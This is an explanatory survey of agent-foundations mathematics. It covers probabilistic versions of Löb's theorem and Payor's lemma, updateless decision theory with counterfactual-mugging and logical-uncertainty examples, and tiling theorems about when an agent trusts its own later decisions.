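Let Likely(x) mean that the agent's own probability for x is above some threshold c, such as 0.9. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would be that if the agent's theory proves Likely(x) → x, it proves x. Demski's *Understanding Trust* credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. A contradiction, ⊥, gives a counterexample. If the theory proves that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it also proves that ⊥ has probability 0. It therefore refutes Likely(⊥), and so proves Likely(⊥) → ⊥. By the supposed theorem, it would then prove ⊥. PA avoids this because it can't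 prove □⊥ → ⊥, which states its own consistency.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem fails for probable belief, which doesn't obey the same rules as provability. If x → y and x each have a probability above 0.9, y is only guaranteed a probability above 0.8. In general the threshold falls from c to 2c − 1, so the distribution rule fails. The iteration rule fails too, because it would require the agent to know too much about its own probabilities.

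MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász on how much an agent can know about its own probabilities. Alfred Tarski had proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar paradox. The four showed that such a language can still contain a symbol for the probabilities that an agent gives to the language's sentences. If the probability P(φ) lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, the agent is certain that it does. The agent therefore knows each of its probabilities to any precision, but not exactly.

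### A probabilistic Payor's lemma

Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) replaces the box with Likely and shows that if ⊢ Likely(Likely(x) → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The original proof needs distribution only in step 2, and that step still works for Likely because x → (Likely(x) → x) is a theorem. Whatever provably follows from x must be at least as probable as x, so if the probability of x is above the threshold, the probability of Likely(x) → x is above the same threshold.

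The proof needs two assumptions about the theory in which the agent reasons:

- If it proves x, it proves that x has probability 1.
- If it proves x → y, it proves that y is at least as probable as x.

Demski didn't know whether a theory could consistently combine these assumptions with the ordinary laws of probability. Work by Christiano and his co-authors doesn't answer this, because it deals with an agent's knowledge of its probabilities, whereas the proof requires knowledge of the rules those probabilities obey.

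Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) developed a suitable theory for other purposes in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*. It contains both assumptions, so Payor's argument works in it, and it also contains the usual laws for finite combinations of statements. They prove that the theory is consistent, but that it becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom "if φ has probability 1, then it is certain that φ has probability 1". This axiom is the probabilistic counterpart of iteration, the rule that the usual proof of Löb's theorem needs. The consistency proof uses only the probabilities 0, ½ and 1, so it doesn't show what a realistic agent's beliefs would look like.

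Kumar claims that the logic of Christiano et al. also satisfies the two rules. His proof assumes that a statement has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski points out in a comment that this is false. Let L be equivalent to "my probability for L is below 1". If that probability were below 1, the agent would be certain of this and therefore certain of L, which is a contradiction. So L has probability 1, which makes it false. Kumar later described the framing of his post as "somewhat confused", but he stands by some of its core intuitions.

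Part of his result still holds if we replace "the theory proves" with "the agent is certain". Suppose the agent is certain of Likely(Likely(x) → x) → x.

- If x has a probability above c, so does Likely(x) → x. The agent is certain of this, and therefore certain of x.
- If x has a probability below c, the agent is certain that Likely(x) is false. It is therefore certain of Likely(x) → x, and hence of x, which contradicts the starting point.

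The agent must therefore be certain of x unless the probability of x is exactly c. But L shows that an agent in this logic can be certain of something false, so certainty that everyone will cooperate is weaker than a proof that they will.

### Agents with thresholds

Kumar applies the lemma to three agents with cooperation thresholds a, b and c. Each agent cooperates if its probability for "if E is likely, then E" exceeds its own threshold, where "likely" means having a probability above the highest of the three thresholds. For example, if the thresholds are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, any probability above 0.95 exceeds all three. E then follows from the lemma.

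This argument assumes that all the agents assign the same probabilities. Critch's device removes that assumption by defining Likely(E) to mean that each agent's probability for E exceeds that agent's threshold. The two rules and the proof still hold.

But the agents can now be exploited. Suppose again that one player is a DefectBot. The others can prove that E is false, so they can prove that its probability is 0 and that Likely(E) is false. They can therefore prove Likely(E) → E, and they cooperate with the DefectBot. This is the counterexample to the probabilistic Löb's theorem with E in place of ⊥.

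Having each agent also check that E itself is likely does not fix the problem. By step 2, Likely(E) already implies Likely(Likely(E) → E), so the new condition amounts to Likely(E) alone. Agents that use it may all give E a probability of 0 and defect. Proving that they cooperate would require the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, which is false.

An agent with realistic uncertainty would therefore need some other protection against defectors, and a theorem that doesn't require certainty about the other agents' code. In Kumar's argument, the agents' thresholds are probabilistic, but the theory still has to prove that each agent follows its rule, so the argument doesn't cover an agent that is only 99% sure what program its partner runs.

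A commenter on his post found a way to allow for some unreliability. Suppose the agents' rule ensures only that each one cooperates with a probability above 90%. The chance that at least one of the three defects is then below 30%, so all three cooperate with a probability above 70%. The lemma can be used to prove that the agents assign E a probability above 70%. Demski replied that this is less closely tied to actual cooperation than a proof of E, because it depends on how good the agents' probability estimates are.

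The probabilities in these theorems are uncomputable because they give probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic, so no real agent could have them. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, but the discussion of his 2023 post produced only a rough conjecture for Payor's lemma. The conjecture concerns a statement x that is equivalent to there being a long proof that if x has a short proof, then x is true. If this equivalence has a short proof, x should have a proof of medium length. In May 2026, LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* still described probabilistic cooperation between agents that can read each other's code as something the lemma would provide "if it works out".

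## What should an agent commit to before it has done the mathematics?

The designers of FairBot and its relatives fixed each program's rule before the game began. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) has to work out its own commitments, from the standpoint it had before learning what it now knows. This idea has a precise form for facts about the outside world, but it is much harder to apply to facts the agent learns by calculating, because before it has calculated anything it has little basis for choosing a commitment.

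### One action or a whole policy

Let p be the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Let u be its utility and o its current observation. *Updateless decision theory* describes UDT 1.0, Wei Dai's first version, as the evidential recipe without the step of conditioning on o:

response to o = the action a that maximises E_p(u | my program returns a when it observes o)

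The condition specifies how the program would respond to o without assuming that o occurs, so the expectation also covers worlds in which the agent observes something else. These include worlds in which someone only predicts how the agent would respond to o.

UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, and this can go wrong. In an example from Demski, an agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let g be the probability it gives to pressing green in the other round. Green is then worth 10g and red 5(1 − g), so the agent presses red whenever g is below 1/3. If its prior leads it to expect red, it presses red in both rounds and gets $5. (If the two rounds looked identical, there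 would be only one response to choose, and it would press green.)

Dai fixed this in 2010 with UDT 1.1, which chooses all the responses together:

policy = the π that maximises E_p(u | my program follows π)

There are four policies here, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and the agent picks green for both rounds. But with two actions and 30 possible observations, there would be more than a billion policies. Demski doesn't think anyone could build a powerful agent that settles every response in one huge computation, since a realistic agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. So he still works with UDT 1.0, assuming that the agent faces no coordination problems like the one with the buttons.

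### Paying for a coin that has already landed

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009) is the standard test of whether an agent is updateless. Omega, which predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
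| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Pay when asked** | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the agent knows the coin has landed heads. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory refuses, because paying now only loses $10. A UDT agent still judges its response by the prior, in which heads and tails each have probability one half, so it pays. Demski compares this to a utilitarian calculation over the agent's possible selves, in which one self gives up $10 so that another can get $100.

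The willingness to pay comes from ignoring the observation, not from anything UDT holds about copies or logical links. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the two ideas. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice no longer tells it anything about the money. An updateless agent takes only one box, and so would an updateless version of causal decision theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, by contrast, there is no observation to ignore, and a causal theorist has to accept the logical link between the copies to cooperate.

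### When the coin is a digit of π

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces the coin with a digit of π. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over $100 in the even case. An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so it values a policy of paying at ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 and would like to commit to it.

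Later the agent may compute the digit and prove that it is even. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* says the request then looks like a demand for money on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that is updateless about mathematics pays anyway, because it still judges its policy by the probabilities it had before the calculation ruled out one of the two cases. The post suggests that a programmer would have to give such an agent a permanent "logical prior", which fixes how much it cares about each mathematical possibility, including those it will later refute.

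The logical version also makes things harder for Omega. With a coin, Omega can find out how the agent would respond to heads by running its program with "heads" as the input. But suppose the agent computes the digit for itself. The 10,001st digit is 5, which is odd, so if Omega runs the program on that digit, it only learns what the agent does when the digit is odd. Nesov's Omega performs surgery on the code. Take a program that contains the line

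```
if digit(10001) is odd: pay
```

This program would pay if Omega ran it unchanged. But Omega replaces the test with "false" before running it, and the altered program doesn't pay. Omega concludes that the agent would refuse to pay if the digit were even, so Omega keeps the $10,000.

The surgery is easy here because the test is in a single line. A commenter asked what Omega would do if the coin were the statement that 0 is even, and argued that no objective fact determines what a program would do if the 10,001st digit were even. The answer depends on Omega's code, so no decision procedure could do well against every possible Omega. Nesov replied that the surgery is harder for facts that affect more of the agent's thinking, but that the idea still applies.

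Another comment offers a reason to pay that doesn't involve caring about impossible worlds. If Omega runs altered copies of the agent, an agent that computes "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or Omega changed its code to give that result. It should therefore act as if it didn't know the digit.

### Simulating the predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem, makes a better case for being updateless about mathematics than the example of handing Omega money over a digit of π, which may seem a strange thing to want from an agent. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's program before choosing and find out what is in box B. The predictor can't run the agent in full, but it can still form a good expectation of what the agent will choose from what it knows about how the agent works.

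Suppose the agent runs the predictor first and then compares its two actions. It now knows what is in box B, so conditioning on its own choice doesn't change its beliefs about the contents, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. A predictor that can foresee this reasoning leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't foresee the prediction might have taken only box B and received $1,000,000.

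Ignoring observations doesn't help the agent. It learned the prediction by calculating, so its prior already includes the result. To do well, it must judge its policies by the beliefs it had before it ran the predictor.

### Which earlier beliefs?

A prior about a coin can be ignorant and still sensible, but a bounded reasoner's beliefs about mathematics become sensible only through calculation, which an updateless agent is supposed to disregard. As Demski points out, the first prices in a logical inductor can be almost anything, so commitments based on them are more or less arbitrary.

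Suppose the agent's earliest state gives "2 + 2 = 5" a probability of 20%. Someone offers it $100 if 2 + 2 = 5, in return for $10 if 2 + 2 = 4. Under its early beliefs, the deal is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = $12, so the agent commits to accepting it whenever it is offered. It then loses $10 each time, even after it has learned enough arithmetic to know that it will.

The timing of a commitment matters to groups as well. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* considers parties who will share control of an AI and must decide how much weight to give each party's utility function. If they fix the weights now, the weights will probably look wrong once they know the relevant mathematics. They could also let the AI calculate the weights later with a formal bargaining rule, or bargain now while pretending to know even less than they do.

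### When UDT behaves as if it had updated

A bad prior would do less harm if the agent could still learn from evidence. UDT allows this in many cases, and Demski uses a variant of counterfactual mugging to show when. In this variant, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch several practice tosses before the one that counts. The stakes are still $10 and $100.

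In Version A, if the coin lands tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after the practice tosses it actually saw. Let h be the agent's estimate of the chance of heads after those tosses. Paying is then worth

100(1 − h) − 10h = 100 − 110h

This is positive if h is below 10/11, so the agent should pay below that threshold and refuse above it. With a uniform prior over the bias, k heads in k practice tosses give h = (k + 1)/(k + 2). After eight heads, h is 9/10 and paying gains $1 on average. After ten, h is 11/12 and paying loses about 83 cents on average. A UDT 1.1 agent therefore behaves as if it had updated on the practice tosses.

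In Version B, if the coin lands tails, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would pay across all the sequences of practice tosses it might have seen. Let P(e) be the prior probability of a sequence e. Paying after e adds P(e) to the chance of a reward on tails. Before any tosses, the chance of tails is one half, so paying after e adds $50 × P(e) to the agent's expected reward, at an expected cost of at most $10 × P(e). The agent should therefore pay even after ten heads in a row.

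Omega uses the practice tosses in Version A and ignores them in Version B, and the agent's best policy is to do the same. More generally, we can divide the expected utility of a response into branches, one for each possible observation. If the response to one observation has almost no effect on the value of the other branches or on the probability of each branch, UDT gives the same answer as updating.

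*Doubts about Updatelessness* reaches a similar result with an agent that can look at a clue before it chooses a policy. Omega pays $2 if a certain bit is 1, provided that the agent would pay $1 if the bit were 0. The clue is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it matches the bit 75% of the time. An agent that always pays averages 50 cents, while one that looks at the clue and pays only if it is 1 averages ½ × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 62.5 cents. This holds as long as Omega leaves the clue unchanged when it imagines the other value of the bit. An agent should therefore learn everything it can from facts that Omega will leave unchanged before it chooses a policy.

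If this carried over to mathematics, an agent with a terrible logical prior could still act on most of what it calculates. One obstacle is that the agent uses that same prior to estimate how much the branches affect one another, so if its early beliefs are bad enough, it may see a link where there is none. Another is that it is unclear what counts as an observation when the agent learns by thinking.

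### Thinking a little before committing

Perhaps the agent should think for a while and then commit. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) develops this idea for a logical inductor. The agent runs the inductor for a short time, f(n), and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. The policy is a program that reads the state of the inductor after a longer time, n, and returns an action. The agent can therefore use everything it works out later, but only in the way specified by the policy it chose earlier.

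If f grows slowly enough, this handles several of the problems above:

- In the logical version of counterfactual mugging, the agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to compute by time f(n).
- In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent chooses its policy before it knows the prediction. If the predictor has time to follow that choice, the agent does best with a policy of taking only box B. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident, the best policy takes only box B just over 95% of the time.
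- In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends a letter demanding money if a rare disaster has happened or the agent will pay, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there was no disaster. When the agent compares policies beforehand, it sees that disaster is equally likely either way, so it chooses not to pay.

Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick", because its results depend on f and there is no rule for choosing f. An agent that commits too late already knows the digit or the prediction, while one that commits too early relies on beliefs that are close to random. A slower-growing f makes the agent updateless about easier calculations, but it also has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

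In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier state of the inductor decide how to use the early one, but someone would still have to choose that earlier state. A reply on the post argued for following human intuitions about what to be updateless about, because an agent may hand control to beings that don't exist if it ignores too much of what it has learned, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

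Some problems remain whichever f one chooses. In Troll Bridge, any f that keeps growing eventually gives the early state enough time to find the Löbian argument against crossing, and the agent then stops crossing. (Demski had only sketched this proof and hadn't checked it in detail.) The agent also keeps whatever policy the early state chose, so if that policy doesn't look for improvements, later thinking won't fix it.

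The method does suggest a different view of logical counterfactuals, in which the answer to what would happen if the agent acted differently depends on how much thinking the agent has done, and no answer is uniquely correct. An agent that knows its own output can't easily suppose that it does something else, but an earlier state that doesn't know the output can condition on that action.

### Treating thoughts as observations

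The other approach is to let the agent keep thinking and have a response ready for whatever it comes to believe. This requires a prior over what the agent might conclude. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt that gives partial credit to inconsistent theories. A theory's score is the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint, and a statement's score is that of the highest-scoring theory that contains it. This score determines how much weight to give a false statement about π, but not what the agent would do if the statement were true, which Omega also needs to know.

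Garrabrant's post on obstacles for logical inductors treated reasoning about actions the agent doesn't take and updatelessness as separate problems. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* considers whether solving the first would also solve the second. If the agent could reliably work out how much utility another strategy would have earned, it could use that instead of going back to its earlier beliefs. But this would first require an account of logical counterfactuals, which nobody has.

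A designer can keep theorems away from the reasoner until it has chosen a policy by using a universal inductor, which starts without any theorems and learns them by conditioning. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that the resulting agent is updateless only about which logical theory is true, not about computations. The inductor's traders can still calculate digits of π, and its prices reflect their results.

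Demski proposes that the observation should be the agent's complete list of beliefs, so that a policy assigns an action to every state of belief the agent might reach. This is a problem for a logical inductor, which on any given day has prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence stating a whole future price list is far longer than any of these, so the inductor has no well-founded probability for reaching a given state of belief, which it needs to compare policies.

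Martín Soto and Demski addressed this in their 2023 work on logically updateless decision-making. They added rationality conditions that let them define a version of UDT for such a reasoner. Demski later judged that version not very good, and it didn't lead to a proof that the agent would keep its own way of deciding. Soto also proposed that an agent that believes a general statement should believe its instances to the same extent, even when they are extremely long. This would help the agent apply what it knows about short sentences to long ones.

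Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, which Demski describes from unpublished work, deals with the size problem more directly. It begins with a logical inductor and keeps the prices of the sentences that traders buy and sell, apart from some rounding. The prices of the much longer sentences don't affect whether anyone can exploit the market, so Eisenstat is free to set them by two rules:

- Given that a future price list is Q, the probability of a sentence φ is the price of φ in Q.
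- Today's probability of φ is the average of its prices in tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by how likely each list is.

Suppose the price of φ is 0.6 today and will be either 0.9 or 0.3 tomorrow. By the second rule, the two possible price lists must each have a probability of one half. If the price rises to 0.9, the agent has made an ordinary Bayesian update on observing the new price list. A policy can specify what to do after each possible list.

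The rules also have a trivial solution, in which the agent is always certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Whenever a price changes, the agent updates on something it considered impossible. Demski concludes that the construction is incomplete. The construction also supplies only the observations. UDT still needs reasonable beliefs about what follows from each response to them, and Demski can only conjecture which further conditions would provide those beliefs.

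In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) concludes from his work with Demski and later discussions that there is probably no fully satisfactory way to implement updatelessness. He also doesn't expect even superintelligent agents to be updateless automatically.

### Should an agent want to be updateless at all?

If no satisfactory method exists, perhaps updatelessness is the wrong goal. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues this for mathematics by putting a universal inductor through the mugging with stakes of $2 and $1. Once the inductor has seen enough digits of a sequence, it can predict a distant digit with near certainty. If it expects the digit for which Omega pays, it commits to paying, which costs almost nothing because Omega will almost certainly never ask for the $1. If it expects the other digit, it refuses. It therefore collects $2 whenever the digit is the one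 for which Omega pays, and almost never loses $1.

Omega can't reliably prevent this by altering the agent's calculation of the digit, because the inductor's traders calculate it in a vast number of ways, some encrypted and some using algorithms nobody has invented yet. Omega can alter the obvious calculations but will miss others. Suppose two inductors behave alike in reality, but one relies mostly on calculations that Omega finds and the other on ones that it misses. Omega may then reward only the second. The post treats the problem as unfair because the reward depends on how the agent thinks and not on what it does. It suggests that such problems are really about controlling the computation that the predictor runs, and that an agent needn't care about mathematically impossible worlds.

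One reply in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* proposes using proof length to define what Omega should conclude. If the digit is odd, Omega compares the shortest proof that an even digit would lead the agent to pay with the shortest proof that it wouldn't, and accepts the shorter one. A critic asked why an agent should lose out just because the digit has a very short proof. The reply's defender answered that the agent would then have known the digit before it could commit, and so would have had no reason to commit. But the proposal makes logical counterfactuals depend on proof length, as Garrabrant's refuted conjecture did.

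The unfairness objection is weaker against Agent Simulates Predictor, because that predictor only has to estimate what the agent will do. It doesn't have to imagine that a false statement of arithmetic is true. The agent loses $999,000 if it can't stop itself from using what it has calculated. Someone who rejects the logical version of the mugging can still want an agent that handles this case.

A broader objection, which applies to ordinary coins too, is that functional decision theory isn't a rival to causal and evidential decision theory, because it addresses a different subject. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* takes up this objection and proposes calling that subject "commitment theory". A causal decision theorist can agree that it would be wise to sign a contract before Omega tosses the coin, and still hold that someone who never signed one should keep the $10.

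Supporters of updatelessness answer that the choice of procedure comes first. A designer must build one program to face both heads and tails, and the program that pays earns $45 more on average. They also find it odd that an agent would work against itself by paying beforehand to restrict its later actions. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based form of causal decision theory that does not condition on some observations. He counts this as a virtue when the agent needs to give reliable assurances. For example, a threat to retaliate deters nobody if everyone knows that the agent will reconsider once retaliation is pointless.

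But an agent that refuses to pay after heads isn't necessarily acting against its own goals. It may care only about what happens in the actual world, and it now knows which world that is. Before the toss, it would still accept the deal, because either world could turn out to be the actual one. The two sides therefore disagree partly about values, namely whether gains in a world that turned out not to exist should still count.

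In the discussion of logical probabilities, one commenter gave a further reason to treat mathematics differently. In the usual description of UDT, the agent has a fixed collection of possible worlds and learns from an observation only where in that collection it is. A mathematical discovery can show that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes the value of every policy. The agent then has to balance its original valuation against the corrected one. The commenter didn't know how to do that in general, but thought an agent in the logical mugging should probably not pay.

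## When can an agent trust its own later decisions?

If an agent always acts as its earlier self would have wanted, the earlier self has no reason to restrict its later choices. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is meant to have this property, which causal decision theory lacks. Suppose a causal agent learns that the predictor in Newcomb's problem will study its program tomorrow and offer it the boxes next week. Tonight the agent can still influence the prediction, so causal decision theory recommends that it rewrite itself to use a different decision theory, one that recommends taking only box B.

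In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport look for agents that have no wish to switch. They treat an agent as a series of moments, each with one decision to make. One moment trusts another if it wouldn't modify the other given the chance. A set of properties tiles if, in an agent that has them, earlier moments trust later ones even when they could remove those properties. The word suggests a pattern that repeats over time, like tiles across a floor. A single property rarely tiles by itself. For example, if an agent keeps its goals only because it reasons in a certain way, it has to keep that way of reasoning too.

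*Seeking Collaborators*, a description of Demski's research project on tiling, calls the two parties the predecessor and the successor. They are usually the same agent at different times. Demski and his co-authors hope eventually to work out when an AI system will keep its own safeguards, when people have good reason to trust it, and when it will let them correct it or switch it off. They think the theorems are still far from offering practical advice on any of this.

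### The Löbian obstacle

Early work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on proofs. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that such an agent trusts later agents by proving that whatever they conclude will be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such proofs.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, perhaps on a faster computer. Let S(b) be the sentence "if the successor does b, nothing terrible happens". The agent may hand over only if it can prove S(b) for every action b the successor could take. It might argue as follows:

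1. The successor does b only if it finds a PA proof of S(b). So if it does b, then □S(b).
2. Whatever PA proves is true. So if □S(b), then S(b).
3. Therefore, if the successor does b, nothing terrible happens.

The agent can establish step 1 from the successor's code. But step 2 relies on □S(b) → S(b), and by Löb's theorem PA proves this implication only if it proves S(b). Knowing how careful the successor is therefore doesn't help the agent, which still has to prove each S(b) separately.

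An agent can't trust its successor's decisions about some actions. Let b be an action that is certain to end in disaster. If PA is consistent, the successor will never do b. But an inconsistent PA would prove that every action is safe, and the successor would then do b. So S(b) is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove. One such action is enough to prevent the hand-over, even though the successor would never choose it.

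An agent with stronger axioms than PA's, including the axiom that PA proves only truths, can approve a successor that uses PA. That successor can approve only agents weaker than itself, so the axioms get weaker with each generation. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* describes tiling for proof-based agents as fairly well understood, provided the chain of successors is finite. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that an agent can't consistently trust a reasoning system more powerful than its own, even though it would like to build a successor that uses one.

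*Working through a small tiling result* suggests a weaker standard, in which the program tries to prove only that there will be safety proofs for its future actions, not that the actions will be safe. In the argument above, that means stopping at step 1. People who trust PA can then infer that the actions are safe, although the program never infers this itself. The post says the method will probably be brittle, and notes that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

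An agent that reasons with probabilities might avoid the obstacle, since Löb's theorem fails if we read □ as "highly probable". Such an agent compares the utility it expects from leaving its successor alone with the utility it expects from interfering, so it may hand over control even if it thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the successor's reasoning is wrong. But avoiding the obstacle doesn't show that the agent will trust its successor. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* lists conditions that an expected-utility maximiser would have to meet. A logical inductor meets some of them in the limit, but the post warns that its proof may have serious problems.

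### Choosing every response at once

*Understanding Trust* proves tiling theorems for both UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy, and UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately.

In the theorems, a self-modifying action overwrites the agent's responses to certain observations. Every such action has a double that looks the same to everyone else but leaves the agent's responses unchanged. If the action is a robot soldering its own circuits, the double is the robot pretending to solder them. Replacing each self-modification in a policy with its double, and writing the forced responses directly into the policy, gives the effective policy, which behaves the same way outwardly but modifies nothing. Demski and his co-authors assume that modifications are certain to work and that this procedure always leads to one definite policy, which rules out endless loops of modifications.

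The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one further assumption, Policy Fairness: if two policies have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility. It follows that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. Take any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy is also among those that UDT 1.1 compares, and by Policy Fairness it is just as good. The self-modifying policy therefore can't be better than all the policies that leave the agent alone. (The two may tie, so the theorem doesn't say that the agent will never modify itself.)

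Demski and his co-authors don't find this result very satisfying. UDT 1.1 fixes every response in a single calculation, so the agent never has to trust its later decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed a stricter standard, the Vingean Principle, which requires a tiling result to allow for a predecessor that can't predict what its successor will do. The predecessor must base its trust on general facts about how the successor decides. Similarly, the designer of a strong chess program can expect it to beat her without knowing which moves it will make.

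### Choosing one response at a time

UDT 1.0 fits this standard better, since it chooses each response while uncertain about the others. But it can coordinate badly with itself, as in the two-round button game, which pays $10 for pressing green twice and $5 for pressing red twice. If the agent in round one assigns a probability of 0.2 to pressing green in round two, it values green at $2 and red at $4, so it presses red.

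Suppose the agent also has a third option, which presses green and forces it to press green in round two. This option is worth $10. The agent strictly prefers to modify itself this way, because it doesn't expect to press green in round two otherwise.

The theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out such cases by adding a second assumption, Policy Coordination. It requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent actually follows, the agent judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as what it actually does in the same situation. The agent in the button game violates this assumption. Pressing green twice without self-modifying is worth $10, the most any policy can earn, but the agent values the first green press at only $2 and the self-modifying option at $10.

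Given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did in some situation, so that its actual policy included that action. The effective version of this policy is equally good by Policy Fairness, so by Policy Coordination the agent judges the effective policy's corresponding action to be at least as good. But that action does not modify the agent, which contradicts the strict preference.

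This proof reveals almost nothing about how the agent decides. In the button game, the agent wants to modify itself to correct a set of choices that look right one at a time but do badly together. Policy Coordination is the assumption that the agent never makes such choices. Demski and his co-authors admit that their agent trusts itself because they make the "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good.

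### Knowing the rule but not the action

Their most ambitious theorem gives the agent a reason for its trust. Here is a small example. On Monday, an agent packs either a rope or a tent for a trip, and on Tuesday it takes either the ridge or the valley. Its prior gives these expected utilities:

| | Ridge on Tuesday | Valley on Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rope on Monday** | 8 | 4 |
| **Tent on Monday** | 6 | 3 |

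On Monday it can also pack the rope and rewrite its program so that it is sure to take the ridge. The theorem says that a UDT 1.0 agent won't strictly prefer to do this, under five assumptions ("argmax" is the mathematical term for whichever option has the highest value):

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and it can't force a further modification.
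- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A modification is worth as much as its harmless double would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility, but it needn't know which action that is.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination of actions.
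- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Suppose the agent assumes only that its later action will be the one from the best combination, and then picks its best earlier action. It must expect at least as much utility as the best combination would give it.

Applied to the trip, the proof goes like this:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, packing the rope and rewriting the program is worth the same as packing the rope and taking the ridge, which is 8.
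2. The best combination that leaves the program alone is worth at least that much. Here it is also 8.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, packing the rope and then taking "whichever route belongs to the best combination" is worth at least 8.
4. By Action Coordination, that is also the route that will look best by itself on Tuesday.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent will take that route anyway. So packing the rope and leaving the program alone is worth at least 8, and rewriting it gains nothing.

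In this argument, the agent never identifies the route. It trusts its Tuesday self because it knows what rule that self follows. Demski and his co-authors therefore regard the result as Vingean.

Step 3 is the weak point. Suppose that on Monday the agent hasn't worked out which route its rule will select, and gives the ridge a probability of 0.75. Packing the rope is then worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7. Rewriting the program is worth 8, so the agent rewrites it, even though it would have made the same choice without the rewrite.

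Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to value its unknown choice at 8. Demski and his co-authors compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They say the assumption almost violates the Vingean Principle, because the agent's estimates have to be as good as if it knew its later action.

If an agent has fully coherent probabilities and a single later action is best, the theorem applies only if the agent is already certain it will take that action. If q is the probability of taking the ridge after packing the rope, then packing the rope is worth 8q + 4(1 − q), which reaches 8 only if q = 1. The same holds in other cases because an average can equal its single highest term only if that term has all the weight. The theorem therefore allows uncertainty about the later action only when several actions are tied for best,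 or when the agent's probabilities aren't fully coherent. A bounded reasoner's probabilities usually aren't, but then the theorem needs a separate account of how such a reasoner should form its expectations.

The agent must also have expectations about its own expectations. The framework for self-referential probabilities by Paul Christiano and his co-authors could handle this consistently, but no real agent could compute it. The limits on self-modification are also severe. Demski and his co-authors think they can relax these limits a good deal, though perhaps not entirely for an agent that learns from experience, because it will never have seen all the consequences of a modification that permanently changes infinitely many later decisions.

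### What counts as a fair test

All three theorems assume some kind of fairness. A decision problem is fair if an agent's success depends on what it chooses and not on how it is built. A fair environment may punish agents for walking east, because they can walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python or for what Yudkowsky calls their "ritual of cognition". Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is fair because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take.

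A tiling theorem needs a condition like this, because an environment could otherwise punish agents simply for leaving themselves unmodified. But the condition excludes many situations in which an agent has good reason to change itself. For example, an agent that meets CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, does best to rewrite itself as CliqueBot. Pretending wouldn't help, because CliqueBot reads the agent's code.

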